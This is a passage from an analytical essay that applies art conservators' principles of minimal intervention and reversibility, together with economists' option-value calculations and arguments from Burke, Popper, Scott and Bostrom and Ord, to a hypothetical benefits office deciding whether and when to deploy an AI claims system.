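This evidence makes it hard to maintain that interventions generally do more harm than good, but it is weaker evidence that caution was unnecessary. The reviews cover approved projects, and by Kovaka's own account people in the field still default to restraint, so the worst proposals may never have been approved. Researchers also leave many outcomes unrecorded. And a good average doesn't rule out severe, irreversible harm in a single case, such as an introduced predator that spreads across an island and that nobody can remove.

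Some philosophers object to interference however well it works. Elliot argued in 1982 that restored land lacks the authenticity of undisturbed land, much as a perfect forgery lacks the value of the original painting. Katz has also argued that intervention reduces nature's value, and Ruskin made nearly the same complaint about recarved stone. This objection is a good reason not to let a mining company dig up a sand dune on the promise of rebuilding it. But once the company has dug up the dune, the original is gone whether or not anyone rebuilds it, so the objection gives much less reason to leave the hole.

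Anyone restoring land also has to choose a baseline, the state against which to measure change, because a living landscape doesn't come with one. Jones and Pausas (2026), in *A dynamic view of nature*, point out that nobody can keep an ecosystem like an ancient manuscript in a climate-controlled chamber, and that the states people want to preserve are only "ephemeral snapshots". If sheep leave a wildflower meadow that farmers have grazed for centuries, shrubs and then trees will probably take over. A warden who wants the meadow as it was in 1900 will have to graze or mow it indefinitely, while one who wants to interfere as little as possible will end up with a wood, and measurement can't show which of them is right. Davis (2024) finds the same split in the word "naturalness", which has very different implications for people who value fidelity to the past and people who value non-intervention.

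Choosing a minimum target doesn't avoid the problem either. Brann, Lee and Hale (2023) argue in *The bear minimum* that any minimal standard for successful conservation leaves out some aims worth pursuing.

Buildings change more slowly, but their restorers also have to choose which date to restore them to. At Knossos in Crete, the archaeologist Arthur Evans rebuilt parts of a Bronze Age palace, partly to stabilise the ruins. Stanley-Price cites the complaint that visitors now easily forget that Knossos is also the largest Neolithic site on the island and one of its two largest Greek and Roman sites. Yet he would let some mistaken reconstructions stay as part of the history of ideas, which means that later restorers can end up having to preserve an earlier restorer's error.

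### Losing the skill to do more

Some conservators suspect that minimum intervention is motivated more by budgets than by respect for old things. In *Conservation principles*, a message to a conservators' mailing list, Hassard (2006) quoted an unnamed senior colleague who called it a "ploy to save money and to cover up a lack of skills". Hassard listed modern substitutes, such as car-body filler for carved wood and digital photographs for missing veneer, and asked whether anyone could name one that took more skill than the traditional repair.

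In *Conservation principles*, a reply on the same list, Proctor (2006) conceded that the phrase makes a very convenient excuse. But he understood it as an attempt to preserve an object's authenticity without disturbing original material, and said that this often takes more time and skill, as when a tear is rewoven instead of patched. He sometimes had to explain to clients why the less invasive treatment cost more. Hassard was passing on one person's opinion and Proctor was describing his own trade, so the exchange doesn't establish how often either was right.

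Restorers in the nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries often lined undamaged paintings as a precaution. At a conference in Greenwich in 1974, the conservator Westby Percival-Prescott explained that linings age and have to be replaced, and that each replacement damages the painting a little more. He called for a moratorium on lining. Proctor remembers that some of his own teachers thought Percival-Prescott was an alarmist.

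Later laboratory tests partly supported Percival-Prescott. One set suggested that simple linings stuck only to the back of the canvas were unlikely to protect a sensitive painting from changes in humidity. A wax-resin lining did slow the painting's response, but it had soaked through both canvases and so had the old problem of being hard to remove. Another group got good results from a stiff synthetic lining, but its adhesive soaked in too.

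Conservators did cut back on lining. *Lining at the National Maritime Museum and at the Courtauld Institute* traces the change through the museum's treatment reports from 1965 to 2000. Linings became less common, and strip-linings, which reinforce only the edges of the canvas, appeared in 1974 and soon became routine. In 2000 the museum's conservators moved to a studio with no room for the heated vacuum table used in lining, and they sent major structural work to private studios.

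Many older linings have since begun to fail, and thousands of lined old masters are starting to need treatment again. Enfilade's *Getty Foundation Launches Conserving Canvas* (2018) describes museum paintings with structural failures that go untreated, largely because conservators feel too inexperienced to work on them safely. Waiting can make things worse because an ageing lining can damage the painting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Conserving Canvas'* (2018). "Knowledge is disappearing," Antoine Wilmering of the Getty Foundation told the newspaper. The foundation was launching a programme to fund training, so it had a reason to stress the shortage of expertise, and "many" paintings is an imprecise figure. Still, the foundation is unlikely to have invented conservators' fear of working on linings.

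A defender of minimal intervention could answer that these museums are breaking the rule, because a painting that is coming away from its lining needs treatment. Under Article 2.4 of the Burra Charter, places of cultural significance should not be "left in a vulnerable state", and Morris made the same point about roofs in 1879. The defender could add that these paintings need another treatment partly because earlier restorers lined so many paintings that didn't need it. The rule also doesn't forbid lining. Getty's *The Hidden World of Canvas Lining* describes the aim of every lining method as safe support "with minimal intervention".

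This answer works for individual paintings but doesn't fully explain how the skill was lost. Every conservator who decided against a lining after 1974 may have been right about the painting in front of her, but together these decisions left later conservators with too little practice at an operation that some paintings would need. To preserve the skill, somebody has to go on lining paintings, as conservators have been doing at a workshop in the Palazzo Barberini in Rome.

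## What is it worth to keep a choice open?

Keeping a workshop's conservators in practice at lining paintings costs money every year, even though a given painting may never need lining. Economists would say the money buys a real option, which is the ability, without the obligation, to make or change a practical decision later, when people know more. They can sometimes calculate what a real option is worth, and nobody should spend or give up more than that to keep it.

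### A good bet that is better put off

The director of the benefits office can do the calculation with a few invented figures, in millions of dollars and ignoring interest. If she moves every claim to the AI system now and dismisses the caseworkers, the office gains 10 in the first year from faster and cheaper decisions. The value of the later years depends on how well the system handles unusual claims, which nobody knows yet. She thinks there is a 0.6 probability that it will handle them well, making the later years worth 100 in total. If it handles them badly, those years cost 80 in wrong refusals, appeals and hardship. Deploying now therefore has an expected value of 10 + (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 80), or 38. The usual rule in cost-benefit analysis is to go ahead when the expected value is positive, so she would sign the contract.

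But suppose she could put off the decision for a year and would know by then how well the system copes. She would lose the first year's 10, but she would deploy the system only if it coped well, and otherwise stay with her caseworkers. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 100, or 60, well above 38.

| What the office does | System copes well (0.6) | System copes badly (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
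| Deploys now, with no way back | 110 | −70 | 38 |
| Waits a year, learns, then decides | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Waits a year, learns nothing, then deploys | 100 | −80 | 28 |
| Deploys now, with an exit cost of R | 110 | 10 − R | 70 − 0.4R |
| Never deploys | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, established the general result behind these sums. When a step is irreversible and more information is coming, a positive expected value isn't enough to justify taking the step now. Arrow and Fisher studied activities with uncertain environmental costs, and Henry studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain future amounts with their averages will take irreversible steps too often. This holds even for planners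 who don't mind risk, such as the director in the example, who should wait even though she cares only about averages.

The proof compares choosing after she learns with choosing before. If she learns first, she can take the better outcome in each case, 100 or 0, for an average of 60. If she has to choose first, the best she can do is deploy, which averages 28, compared with 0 for not deploying. Picking the best outcome in each case can never give a lower average than picking one course for every case.

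The difference between 60 and 28 is 32, which Arrow and Fisher call quasi-option value. It is the value of what she can learn before an irreversible decision if she postpones it. Here it equals 0.4 × 80, the expected loss that the information lets her avoid.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, compare the value of keeping the choice open to a tax on the irreversible step. A director who ignored the chance of learning would value deployment now at 38 and deployment next year at 28, so she would deploy now. If she were charged 32 for deploying now, she would compare 6 with 28 and correctly wait. The later years have the same average value whether she deploys now or next year without learning anything first, so deploying now adds only the first year's benefit. If deployment can't be reversed, deploying now is therefore better than waiting only if that benefit exceeds 32.

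Irreversible steps can still be justified. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's view that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which planners then weigh against the costs as usual. The office's director, for example, should go ahead if she is confident enough. If she thought the system had a 0.9 probability of coping well, learning would save her only 0.1 × 80, or 8, which is less than the 10 she would lose by waiting. The break-even probability is 0.875. The ordinary rule would have her deploy above about 0.39, so it gives the wrong answer for probabilities between about 0.39 and 0.875.

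Quasi-option value is also easy to count twice. Fisher and Hanemann describe it as a correction for an analysis that ignores learning. A director who has worked out that waiting is worth 60 has already included this value, and shouldn't add another 32 for flexibility.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, tried the method on a partly hypothetical case. A perennial wild relative of corn grows in a remote mountain area of the Mexican state of Jalisco. Breeders might use it to produce a crop that comes up again each year, but only if nobody develops the area first. Fisher and Hanemann put the expected future benefits of development at $3.1 billion and those of preservation at less than $0.8 billion. Even so, the option value came to $328 million. Development made sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that, whereas a planner who ignored the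 prospect of learning would have developed the land for any immediate gain. The exact amount doesn't mean much, because Fisher and Hanemann chose several of the inputs themselves, including a 25% chance that preservation would pay off.

Estimates for real decisions are scarce. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues. They found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but that it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values right, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value people placed on being able to wait a year and learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water. Neither finding transfers easily to a benefits office, but the Costa Rican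 one suggests that if the director's figures of 100 and 80 are badly wrong, a careful calculation of option value won't make up for the error.

The result is also clearest when the choice is all or nothing. Hanemann (1989) noted in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions need changing when a planner can develop part of the land. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had generally recognised, but it can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. Claimants who can't pay this month's rent are in roughly that position. A better service next year does little to compensate them, so a director who treats benefits in the two years as interchangeable will overstate the value of waiting.

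### Why there are two option values

Business economists usually calculate the value of an option differently, following a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. They take the best the director can do if she is free to wait and subtract the best she can do if she must act now or never. She can get 60 if she is free to wait, but otherwise she would deploy at once and get 38. The Dixit–Pindyck value is therefore 22, which is the quasi-option value of 32 minus the 10 she gives up by waiting.

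Economists once disagreed over whether the Dixit–Pindyck option value and the quasi-option value were the same. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that they were, and hoped environmental economists could therefore use the much larger body of results on financial options. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into the quasi-option value, which is the value of new information, and the value of postponement apart from any information. For the office, postponement alone is worth 28 − 38, or −10. Fisher later conceded the point, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

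The same 2015 paper works through Dixit and Pindyck's example of a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 now. Next year the price will move to either 100 or 300, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 600. Waiting to see the price before deciding is worth 772.7, and committing today to build next year is worth 545.5. The Dixit–Pindyck value is 772.7 − 600, or about 173, and the quasi-option value is 772.7 − 545.5, or about 227. The difference between the two values is again the cost of delaying without learning anything.

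The two values are sometimes equal. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, traced the difference to an assumption about what the decision-maker would do if no information were coming. If the director thought the AI system had only a 0.3 probability of coping well, she wouldn't deploy it now or later without better news, and both values would be 30. The values differ when the project already looks attractive, as it does at 0.6, which is when she most needs advice.

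Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives a decision rule for each value. If the Dixit–Pindyck value is above zero, the decision-maker should postpone. If she uses quasi-option value, she has to add the simple option value, which is Traeger's term for the worth of being able to carry out the project later without having learned anything, and compare the sum with the project's value. For the office, the simple option value is 28 and the quasi-option value is 32. Their sum of 60 is more than the project's 38, so the director should wait. If she compared only the quasi-option value with the project's 38, she would wrongly deploy at once.

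The 2015 paper concludes that quasi-option value has little practical use, partly because it stays the same however large the immediate benefits are. If the first-year benefit rose from 10 to 20, the Dixit–Pindyck value would fall from 22 to 12, but the quasi-option value would still be 32. This is a fair criticism of using quasi-option value alone to decide when to act. But it still isolates what the information is worth, which a director needs to know to decide how hard to look for it. If a consultant offered a year-long study that would settle how well the system copes, she should pay no more than the Dixit–Pindyck value of 22, since at any higher price she would do better to deploy immediately.

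Authors use "quasi-option value" for different figures, so readers who go on to the literature need to check which one an author means. The OECD chapter defines it as how much more waiting is worth than the better of acting now and never acting. For the office, that is 22, which Traeger would call the Dixit–Pindyck value.

### What a way back is worth

So far the director has had to choose between committing permanently and waiting. Suppose instead that she deploys now but keeps a fallback, so she can withdraw the system at an exit cost of R if it performs badly. She still gets 10 in the first year. In the good case she also gets 100, and in the bad case she pays R instead of losing 80. Deploying with a fallback is worth 10 + 60 − 0.4R, or 70 − 0.4R.

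Deployment with the option to withdraw beats waiting whenever the exit cost, R, is below 25. At an exit cost of 10, deployment is worth 66, against 60 for waiting, because the office gets the benefit of the first year and can still act on what it learns. At an exit cost of 40, deployment is worth 54, so she should wait, though deploying would still be much better than deploying with no way to withdraw. Once R reaches 80, withdrawing costs as much as keeping the bad system, and the value drops back to 38.

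If she could withdraw for free, the value of deployment would rise from 38 to 70. This increase of 32 equals the quasi-option value, because both come from avoiding a 0.4 chance of losing 80. She can avoid that loss by learning before she deploys or by withdrawing afterwards. If she learns first, she gives up the first year's benefit, whereas withdrawing afterwards costs her R, but only in the bad case.

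The office has to pay for the fallback even in the good case. With an exit cost of 10, deployment is worth 6 more than waiting, so the director could spend up to 6 on staff and old software during the year before waiting became the better choice. If a proper fallback costs 8, buying a cheaper one for 3 works only if it still keeps the exit cost near 10. If the exit cost rises to 30, deployment is worth 55, and she has still spent 3 on the fallback.

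The result depends on finding out within the year that the system is failing. A system that made subtle mistakes for five years would do much of its damage before anyone thought of withdrawing it, and R should include that damage too.

### How far benefits should exceed costs

The director in the example faces one decision this year and one next year, but many investors can act on any day while the project's value keeps changing. Pindyck's 1990 paper on irreversible investment also covers this case and gives a formula for how valuable a project should be before a firm commits.

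The formula assumes that the project's value moves up and down at random, roughly as a share price does, and that the firm cannot recover the cost of investing. The firm should invest when the project's value reaches β/(β − 1) times its cost, where

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²].

Here r is the interest rate. The payout rate, δ, is the share of the project's value that the firm misses out on each year it delays the project. The volatility, σ, measures how widely that value swings in a year.

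β describes how expensive it is to hold out for a better moment. In this model, a promise of one dollar on the day the project's value first doubles is worth (½)^β dollars today. If β is 2, the promise is worth 25 cents, because the day may be far off or may never come. Suppose a project is now worth exactly what it costs, say 100. A firm that plans to invest when the value reaches 150 will make a profit of 50, but the plan is worth only about 22 today. Holding out for 200 brings a profit of 100 and is worth 25 today. Holding out for 300 brings a profit of 200, but the firm is so much less likely to get there soon that the plan is again worth about 22. The best point is 200, twice the cost, which is what β/(β − 1) gives when β is 2.

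With interest and payout rates of 4%, β is 2 when volatility is 20%, so a firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At 40% volatility, β falls to about 1.37 and the multiple rises to about 3.7. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable because the project's value is more likely to rise a lot, and the firm can still decline to invest if it falls. With no volatility, the multiple would be 1, which is the ordinary rule of investing once a project is worth its cost.

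A higher payout rate lowers the multiple. If volatility stays at 20% but the firm loses 8% of the project's value each year by waiting, instead of 4%, the multiple falls to about 1.4. For the benefits office, the payout includes everything claimants lose while the office waits, so a long backlog is a reason for a lower threshold.

It would be a mistake to tell the director to demand twice the cost, though, because nobody quotes a daily price for the value of an AI system in a benefits office, so she can't measure its volatility. Its value is also more likely to jump when a supplier releases a new version than to drift as a share price does. She can reasonably take from the formula that a small surplus of benefits over costs is a weak reason for an irreversible step when the future is very uncertain, and that the surplus she needs shrinks as waiting becomes more harmful.

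### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

All the calculations in favour of waiting assume that the office will learn something while it waits. In Arrow and Fisher's setting, the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. They were replying to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had pointed out that sometimes the only way to learn what a development will do is to carry it out. In that case, which they call dependent learning, the advice can change from waiting to going ahead.

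If the office can learn how well the system works only by deploying it, the director would give up the first year's benefit by waiting and learn nothing in return. Waiting is then worth 28 and deploying now is worth 38, so she should deploy, even though the system is no better than before and the step is no easier to reverse.

If she can find out how well the system copes only by deploying it, she can use what she learns only if she can still withdraw. With an exit cost of 10, she would again have 66, compared with 38 for deploying with no way back and 28 for waiting.

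Most offices will be somewhere in between. Suppose there is some chance that a year of waiting will settle the matter, perhaps because a similar office publishes its results, and that otherwise the director will be as unsure as she is today. Waiting is then worth 28 plus 32 times that chance, which is better than deploying irreversibly now if the chance is above 10/32, or about 31%. If a director who wants to wait can't name what she expects to find out and where it will come from, the chance is probably below 31%.

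Fisher and Hanemann thought that environmental decisions more often involved independent learning, in which knowledge comes from research rather than from development. Biologists, for example, can study whether a forest's plants have medicinal uses without clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell.

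The benefits office has some questions of each kind. It can run the AI system on closed claims and compare the results with what its caseworkers decided, which is much like studying the plants. It can also read about other offices. But it has to deploy the system to some extent to learn how claimants will behave once they know that software decides their claims, and whether caseworkers will still catch the system's mistakes after six months of mostly agreeing with it.

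How much the office must deploy in order to learn makes a large difference. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. Suppose the office irreversibly moved a tenth of its claims to the system and learned everything it needed to know from them. It would gain 1 in the first year and 2.8 on average from the claims it had moved. It could then make an informed decision about the other nine-tenths, which are worth 54, for a total of 57.8. That is nearly as good as waiting for free information and far better than deploying everywhere. If the office learned very little from a tenth of the claims, because difficult ones are rare, it would have to deploy more widely to learn as much. Fisher and Hanemann concluded that the case for partial development depends on how quickly the returns to further development diminish, and only evidence from the particular case can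 show how quickly they do.

### When nobody uses the option

An option also has value only if somebody can and will use it. The director first needs a real right to act later. If this year's budget for the AI system lapses in December and she can't expect to get it back, waiting means never deploying. Her choice is then between 38 and 0, so she should deploy. The same is true if a rival could take the opportunity while she waits. A public office has no competitors for its claimants, but it may compete with other offices for a supplier's only experienced installation team. Anything that might close the opportunity during the year lowers the value of waiting below 60.

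She also has to notice when it is time to act, and then act. Adner and Levinthal (2004) argued in *What Is Not a Real Option* that the comparison with financial options most often fails at this point. Someone who holds an option on a share can see the share's price but can't change it. The option has an expiry date, and on that day it is obvious whether to use it. Adner and Levinthal call this "wait and see". A company developing a new technology has to "act and see", because its own work changes what the project is worth. It also has no market price to consult and no date by which it must decide.

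In that world it is almost impossible to prove that a project has failed. A disappointing trial shows only that the technology didn't work in that form, for those customers, with that much money. Somebody can always propose more time or a different market, and the people who do often have the most to lose. Senior executives, who are "holding the option", have many projects and lose little by dropping one. Adner and Levinthal describe the project's own managers as "being the option", because their careers may depend on the project. Managers at one technology company told them of a "death row" of projects that the company had formally decided to end but that kept getting reprieves.

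A valuation that assumes prompt withdrawal can therefore be badly wrong. The director valued deployment at 66 with an exit cost of 10. Suppose there is only an even chance that the office would withdraw a failing system, and that otherwise it would carry on and lose the 80. Deployment is then worth 52, and she should have waited. For deployment to be worth more than waiting, she needs to be almost 80% sure that the office would withdraw a failing system.

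Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to set deadlines, milestones and narrow limits on what a project may try before it starts. The benefits office could commit in writing to withdrawing the AI system if, after a year, it makes more errors on disability claims than the caseworkers did. If the supplier then promises that the next version will fix the problem, the director can point to the rule. But AI improves fast enough that the supplier may well be right. Adner and Levinthal accept that strict rules make firms miss discoveries that unsuccessful projects turn up. In *Real options and real tradeoffs*, their reply to critics that same year, they insisted that better project management won't remove this strategic trade-off.

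Their case rests on reasoning, earlier research on organisations and conversations with managers, so it doesn't establish how often firms fail to withdraw. They also thought the options approach worked better for well-specified investments, such as a factory abroad, than for open-ended research. An AI system that decides one defined kind of claim is more like the factory. If the office lets the system spread to whatever tasks it seems good at, failure will be much harder to define.

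### Choices as broad as before

Under Appelbaum's test, a treatment is reversible if it leaves the next conservator as wide a choice as the last one had. The economists' method adds a way to decide which of those options are worth keeping. An option is worth little if nobody is likely to want it or if it would make little difference, even if its loss is permanent.

The method also gives some support to Appelbaum's other test, re-treatability. Suppose the office could never return to its caseworkers but could repair a failing AI system well enough to cut the loss from 80 to 20. Deployment would be worth 70 − (0.4 × 20), or 62, slightly more than waiting. The result would be the same if the office could return to its caseworkers at an exit cost of 20, because the calculation uses the size of the remaining loss, however the office limits it.

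Conservators, however, keep choices open for successors whose purposes they can't predict, while the director can value a choice only if she has thought of a situation in which someone would use it and estimated how likely that is. She would give the handwritten notes on closed cases no value unless she had thought that a former claimant might appeal.

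## Do rules made for artworks hold for institutions?

A conservator who found old writing on the back of a painting would leave it there, even if she couldn't think of anyone who might need it. The director of a benefits office who followed the same principle would keep the handwritten notes on closed cases, but she would have to pay to store them. How closely she should follow the conservator's example depends on how similar a benefits office is to a painting.

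### Where the comparison fits

The office's current staff didn't design it, just as today's restorers didn't paint the frescoes they treat. The director will probably leave long before the office closes, so other people will have to live with her changes. Ideas of good practice also change. Conservators who lined paintings with wax in the 1960s were following good advice for the time, and a director who follows the best advice on AI in 2026 can't be sure it will last any longer.

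Paintings and institutions also both contain knowledge that nobody has fully written down. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of why grand government plans fail, the political scientist James C. Scott describes two East German factories before 1989. Each relied on two employees with modest official positions. One improvised repairs to keep the old machinery running. The other filled a Trabant with goods such as soap powder and good wine, and bartered them for parts the factory couldn't get officially. Neither role was on the organisation chart, so a consultant working from it might have abolished both. Scott calls this practical knowledge mētis and thinks every formal system depends on it.

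Scott also cites a circular from Yale's health clinic as an example of planning for what nobody knows yet. Its writers noted that scientists had discovered many essential nutrients in the previous two decades and would probably find more. They recommended as varied a diet as possible, since it would probably contain some of the undiscovered ones. The same reasoning favours keeping the notes on closed cases, although it works best when variety is cheap, as it is with vegetables.

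### Where it breaks down

The benefits office exists to get money to people who qualify for it. If it stops doing that, keeping its procedures intact is no achievement. Having a function makes minimal intervention easier to apply, because the director can measure a change against it. But few institutions have only one function, and Scott complains that planners tend to pretend otherwise. An appeal hearing, for example, corrects mistakes and also lets a claimant tell an official what happened to her. An AI system that decided appeals from documents alone might correct more mistakes, but the claimant would lose the chance to speak to an official.

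An institution has no original state worth returning to. The restorers of a palace can at least debate which century to choose, but nobody would want to restore a benefits office to its opening day, when the law might have treated a married woman as her husband's dependant. For an office, going back can only mean recovering a standard of service or a range of choices, which is close to what Appelbaum meant by reversibility.

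A painting in a dark, dry store will look much the same in ten years. The director can't preserve the office by leaving it alone, because over the same period caseworkers will retire, new ones will learn the job slightly differently and lawmakers will change the rules. This constant replacement also makes an institution easier to repair than a painting, since a new caseworker can become as good as the old one with training, while new paint can never become original paint. Scott's models for a good institution include common law and language, which last because people keep adapting them.

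The largest difference between institutions and artworks is that an institution can treat people badly. A court that has always disbelieved a certain kind of witness may therefore deserve to be changed quickly and permanently.

### Small steps without artworks

Political thinkers arrived at similar rules independently of restorers. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke compared France's old constitution to a castle with good foundations and some of its walls still standing, which the French could have repaired. He thought one person's reasoning was limited compared with what many generations had learned, so reformers should hesitate to abolish anything that had served people tolerably for a long time. He also described society as a partnership that includes the dead and the unborn, and Ruskin later wrote about old buildings in similar terms. Burke accepted reform,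 and held that a state with no means of changing couldn't preserve itself. His argument gives the director a reason to find out what an old procedure does before she abolishes it, but it doesn't help her tell whether the procedure has lasted because it works or because the people it hurts have no say.

Karl Popper favoured small reforms, but not out of respect for old institutions. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he defended "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers redesign one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance, and attack the most urgent evils instead of aiming at an ideal society. He expected every reform to have unintended effects. If the reform is small, the damage is limited and people can work out what caused it. Suppose a benefits office brings in an AI system, merges with a neighbouring office and rewrites its appeal rules in the same month.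 If refusals then rise by a fifth, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible. This is a reason to take small steps even when each one is easy to undo.

Scott's four rules of thumb are that planners should take small steps and stop to observe after each one, favour changes they can easily undo, plan on surprises, and plan on human inventiveness. The last rule means assuming that people who join a project later will know how to improve it. It would count against an AI system whose settings only the supplier can change. To support small steps, Scott quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who observed that a mouse can fall down a thousand-yard mineshaft and walk away, while a horse would be killed. In a footnote, he allows planners to waive reversibility if catastrophe seems imminent and they have to decide quickly.

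Scott chose his main cases, such as Soviet collective farms and forced resettlement in Tanzania, because they went badly, so they don't show how often bold plans fail. He thinks the danger came from combining contempt for local knowledge with an authoritarian state that could crush resistance, not from planning alone, and he acknowledges that modern social security owes a good deal to the same simplifying habits. A benefits office in a democracy has to answer to courts and voters, but its claimants can't go to another provider, so they have less protection from a bad plan than the customers of an ordinary business.

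### Valuing what exists

Burke, Popper and Scott all recommend caution because people know too little. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason for caution that would hold even if people knew everything. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when people could replace it with something of greater value. He argued that a person can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to her. He acknowledged that "Conservatism is an expensive taste" in a passage discussed on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008).

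The blog's author objects that Cohen turns a feeling into a principle. People wouldn't swap their families for better ones, but perhaps only because love distorts their preferences in a fortunate way. Cohen wanted valuable things conserved whether or not anyone had a personal connection to them. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) instead bases the case for conserving things on people's attachment to them. People become attached to valuable things in their lives, and even to fairly neutral ones, and breaking those attachments hurts.

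Quigley's version is easier for an institution to use because it focuses on who would feel the loss. People in a town may love the small hospital where their children were born. Few people love a benefits office, but a claimant who has trusted one caseworker there for ten years would lose something. The director can weigh that pain against the pain of people waiting in the queue. Neither version gives her a reason to keep a practice that has no value and nobody would miss.

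### Who gains from keeping things as they are?

A rule that favours existing arrangements also favours the people who benefit from them. Thomas Paine replied to Burke in *Rights of Man* (1791) that the dead had no authority to bind the living. Scott favours caution, but he makes a similar complaint about the conservative philosopher Michael Oakeshott. He doubts that Jews, women, the Irish and the working class would feel as blessed by the past as Oakeshott did. He writes that grand schemes often replaced orders so unjust that almost anything new might have seemed better. He also warns against romanticising the old crafts. Masters kept many apprentices longer than the training required because they profited from the labour.

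Reversibility can be the wrong aim. People abolishing slavery shouldn't try to make the change reversible, and constitutional rights are useful largely because the next government can't easily withdraw them. If the benefits office finds that it has been refusing people with foreign names more often than others with the same evidence, it should stop at once and make the practice hard to resume. Reversibility is worth having when the people making a change could reasonably turn out to be wrong about it.

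People may also resist a change simply because it is a change. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call this status quo bias when the resistance is mistaken. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Customers in both groups chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with more reliable service, about 60% preferred what they had, and under 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. In the other group, 58% preferred what they had, and under 6% chose the more reliable service.

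Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. If someone thinks that both increasing and decreasing a quantity would make things worse overall, she has to explain why the present level can't be improved. At most of the values a quantity can take, a small change in one direction or the other would help, so it would be quite a coincidence if the present value were one of the few exceptions.

Suppose caseworkers spend ninety minutes on each claim, and AI summaries could reduce this to sixty. The caseworkers object that the harm from hurried decisions would outweigh the benefit of a shorter queue. The director could ask whether they would prefer two hours per claim and a longer queue. If they would, they have passed the test, and the disagreement is about how to trade care against speed. If they wouldn't, they need to explain why ninety minutes is better than either sixty minutes or two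 hours, since the figure probably came from an old budget negotiation.

The test is less useful for choosing how many claims an AI system should decide by itself. The office's present number is zero, so it can't go any lower, and zero is sometimes the right amount. Bostrom and Ord also accept that their test is less decisive for very large changes, such as moving every claim to the system at once. Clarke (2016) argues that the test applies in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they missed a way for defenders of the status quo to answer it.

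### Caution without bias

One good answer the caseworkers could give is the cost of the transition. Bostrom and Ord themselves say that the United States might sensibly keep its old units of measurement because switching to the better metric system would cost so much. They add that people easily exaggerate such one-time costs, while the benefits of human enhancement, their main subject, would be permanent. An office adopting AI can't count on one-time costs or permanent benefits. If a much better system replaces this one in two years, the caseworkers will have to retrain again.

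The ninety minutes may also serve a purpose that nobody has noticed. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar argument from evolution, that the human heart is probably about the right size because natural selection would have weeded out worse proportions. They accept this only where conditions have stayed the same and selection favoured what people now want. Burke's case for old institutions needs the same conditions, and an office may not meet them. Its procedures may have survived because they satisfied auditors, whether or not they helped claimants. The director can check by watching the caseworkers for a week. She may find that twenty of the ninety minutes go on phoning people who never open letters. If she searches properly and finds no such purpose, the possibility that one exists becomes a poor reason to keep the ninety minutes.

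The other possible answer is uncertainty. Bostrom and Ord say that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from a change are larger than the expected gains. Their comparison leaves out the value of learning before an irreversible step. In the earlier calculation, that value made waiting a year the better choice, even though deploying at once also looked worthwhile. The director could therefore postpone the decision without being biased towards the status quo, but only while she still has more to learn.

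Bostrom and Ord have a second version of the test, which they believe already takes transition costs and risk into account. Suppose a recession doubles the number of claims, and the office adopts AI to keep the wait at eight weeks. When the recession ends, the wait will fall to four weeks if the office keeps the system. Presumably nobody would switch it off just to bring back the eight-week wait. By their reasoning, this strongly suggests that the office should have adopted the system even without a recession.

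The inference is weaker for an office than for the original example, a therapy that raises intelligence. By the end of the recession, the cost of installing the system is sunk, and withdrawing it would add another. The office also has a year's experience of how the system behaves, which it lacked when it adopted it. So it could reasonably keep the system even if adopting it had been a mistake.

### Whose options?

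Appelbaum's test protects the next conservator's choices. In the benefits office, the person who most needs choices may be a claimant, and a decision may permanently harm her before the office reverses it, even if reversing it takes only a minute.

This happened on a large scale in Australia under Robodebt, a scheme that was automated but did not use AI. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government used an automated debt-collection system between July 2015 and November 2019 to recover social security payments. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and properly claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while unemployed. She would then receive a demand for money she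 didn't owe.

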